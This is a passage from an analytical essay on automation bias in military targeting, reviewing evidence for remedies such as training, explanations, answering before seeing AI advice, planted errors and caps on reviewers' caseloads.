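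In both incidents, crews who expected an attack had very little time, and they fired. The system's output matched what the Patriot crew feared but contradicted what the *Vincennes* crew feared. It is therefore risky to assume that officers are generally prone to automation bias or aversion and train them against it, because a Patriot crew that learned to distrust every classification might make the *Vincennes* crew's mistake.

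### Which remedies have evidence behind them

#### Training

Kahn and colleagues see their cadets' results as tentative evidence that education helps, while Parasuraman and Manzey found that training does not prevent automation bias. These findings can both be right, because the cadets still followed some wrong advice. The content of training probably matters more than the amount. In 2008 Jennifer Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey compared people who had experienced an aid's failures during training with people who had only been told that it could fail (*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*). The first group later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though not completely.

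That favours exercises in which the software is convincingly wrong over lectures on its limitations. The exercises should also include cases where the software is right and the trainee's instinct is wrong, or they will teach only suspicion. They should put trainees under a realistic workload, because someone who checks carefully in a quiet classroom may stop checking when the radio is busy.

#### Explanations

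The Israeli study is the best military evidence in favour of explanations. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. Less aversion presumably means participants approved more of the strikes the system proposed. This is an improvement only if the additional approvals were mostly correct, which a comparison between human and AI sources doesn't establish.

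Civilian research suggests that explanations do not always help people catch an AI's errors. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people classify reviews and answer law-school test questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and did not make the human-AI teams more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found a similar danger when explanations are too simple or too demanding, especially for people who know little about AI. Demanding explanations also add to the reviewer's cognitive load.

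An explanation is more likely to help if it directs the reviewer to something they can check. "High confidence, based on activity consistent with weapons storage" gives an analyst nothing specific to check. If the explanation is instead "Lorries seen at night on three dates; most recent image 14 months old", the analyst can read it in a few seconds and see that the next step is to look for a newer image.

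#### Judging before seeing the advice

Asking reviewers to reach their own conclusion before seeing an AI's recommendation should stop them from using it as a shortcut. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and other methods of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, using a task in which 199 participants had to choose healthier ingredients for meals. As a group, the methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations alone did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

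The aircraft experiments cannot confirm the benefit of answering before seeing the advice, because every participant did so and there was no comparison group. Answering first may also have made automation bias look rarer than it would be if participants had seen the recommendation immediately, as users of targeting software normally do.

The method has drawbacks in military use. It takes longer, and a reviewer short of time may enter a careless first answer just to see the recommendation. People can also stick to a first judgement despite contrary evidence, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. The method seems best suited to narrow questions, such as whether a photograph shows anyone living in a building, and to cases where a wrong approval could kill many people.

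#### Planted errors

Planted errors measure how many mistakes reviewers catch, and the experiments on rare errors and varying reliability both suggest that planting errors would also keep reviewers more alert. Wolfe and colleagues found more direct support for this in 2007, when short periods of common targets, with feedback on every answer, helped people keep finding targets after they became rare.

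Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with military targeting staff. Such a trial would need planted errors that resemble real ones, because reviewers could otherwise learn to spot the artificial errors without getting better at catching real ones. It would also need a reliable block between the approval and any weapon, so that a test case that slipped into the real queue could not get someone killed.

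#### Limits on caseload

A cap on cases per reviewer deals with overload more directly than any change to the screen, but the evidence for a particular number is poor. None of these experiments compared reviewers who had 20 cases an hour with reviewers who had 60. The right cap also depends on the cases, since a building in open desert takes less checking than one in a crowded street. If Young and Stanton are right about undemanding work, a very low cap could make reviewers less attentive.

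The flight simulation is better evidence for relieving reviewers of other duties while they review than for capping their cases. Its participants detected failures well when they had nothing else to do. A targeting cell could therefore give the radio and the log to someone else before reducing the number of cases. Either rule works only if recommendations wait when no reviewer is free. If the excess goes through automatically, reviewers may do well on the cases they see while the number of unchecked strikes rises.

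Conklin and colleagues propose adjusting the flow of alerts to the reviewer's workload. Their example is a submarine sailor who monitors cyber alerts on a network of nearly a thousand devices while also helping to track other vessels. They cite a 2023 industry survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. The proposed software would estimate the crew's load from data the submarine already records, without body sensors. More than 15 nearby contacts or three manoeuvres in an hour, for instance, would count as high load. When load is high, the software would handle more of the minor alerts itself and show the sailor only the most serious.

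The paper presents a design, not an experiment. Conklin and colleagues call its central claim, that such data can predict how well people review, "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result". They recognise that handling more alerts automatically could teach the sailor to approve whatever remains. To counter this, they propose recording every hidden alert and periodically requiring a person to review some cases, but they have not tested these safeguards either.

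Their estimate of load could be useful in targeting if it proved accurate, but a targeting cell would have to respond to high load differently from a submarine crew. The crew can usually let software handle a warning about old printer firmware safely. If a targeting cell became overloaded, letting software approve the simpler strikes would remove the human check just when it was failing. The cell would need to slow the flow of recommendations or bring in more reviewers, and commanders would have to accept fewer strikes until it had caught up.
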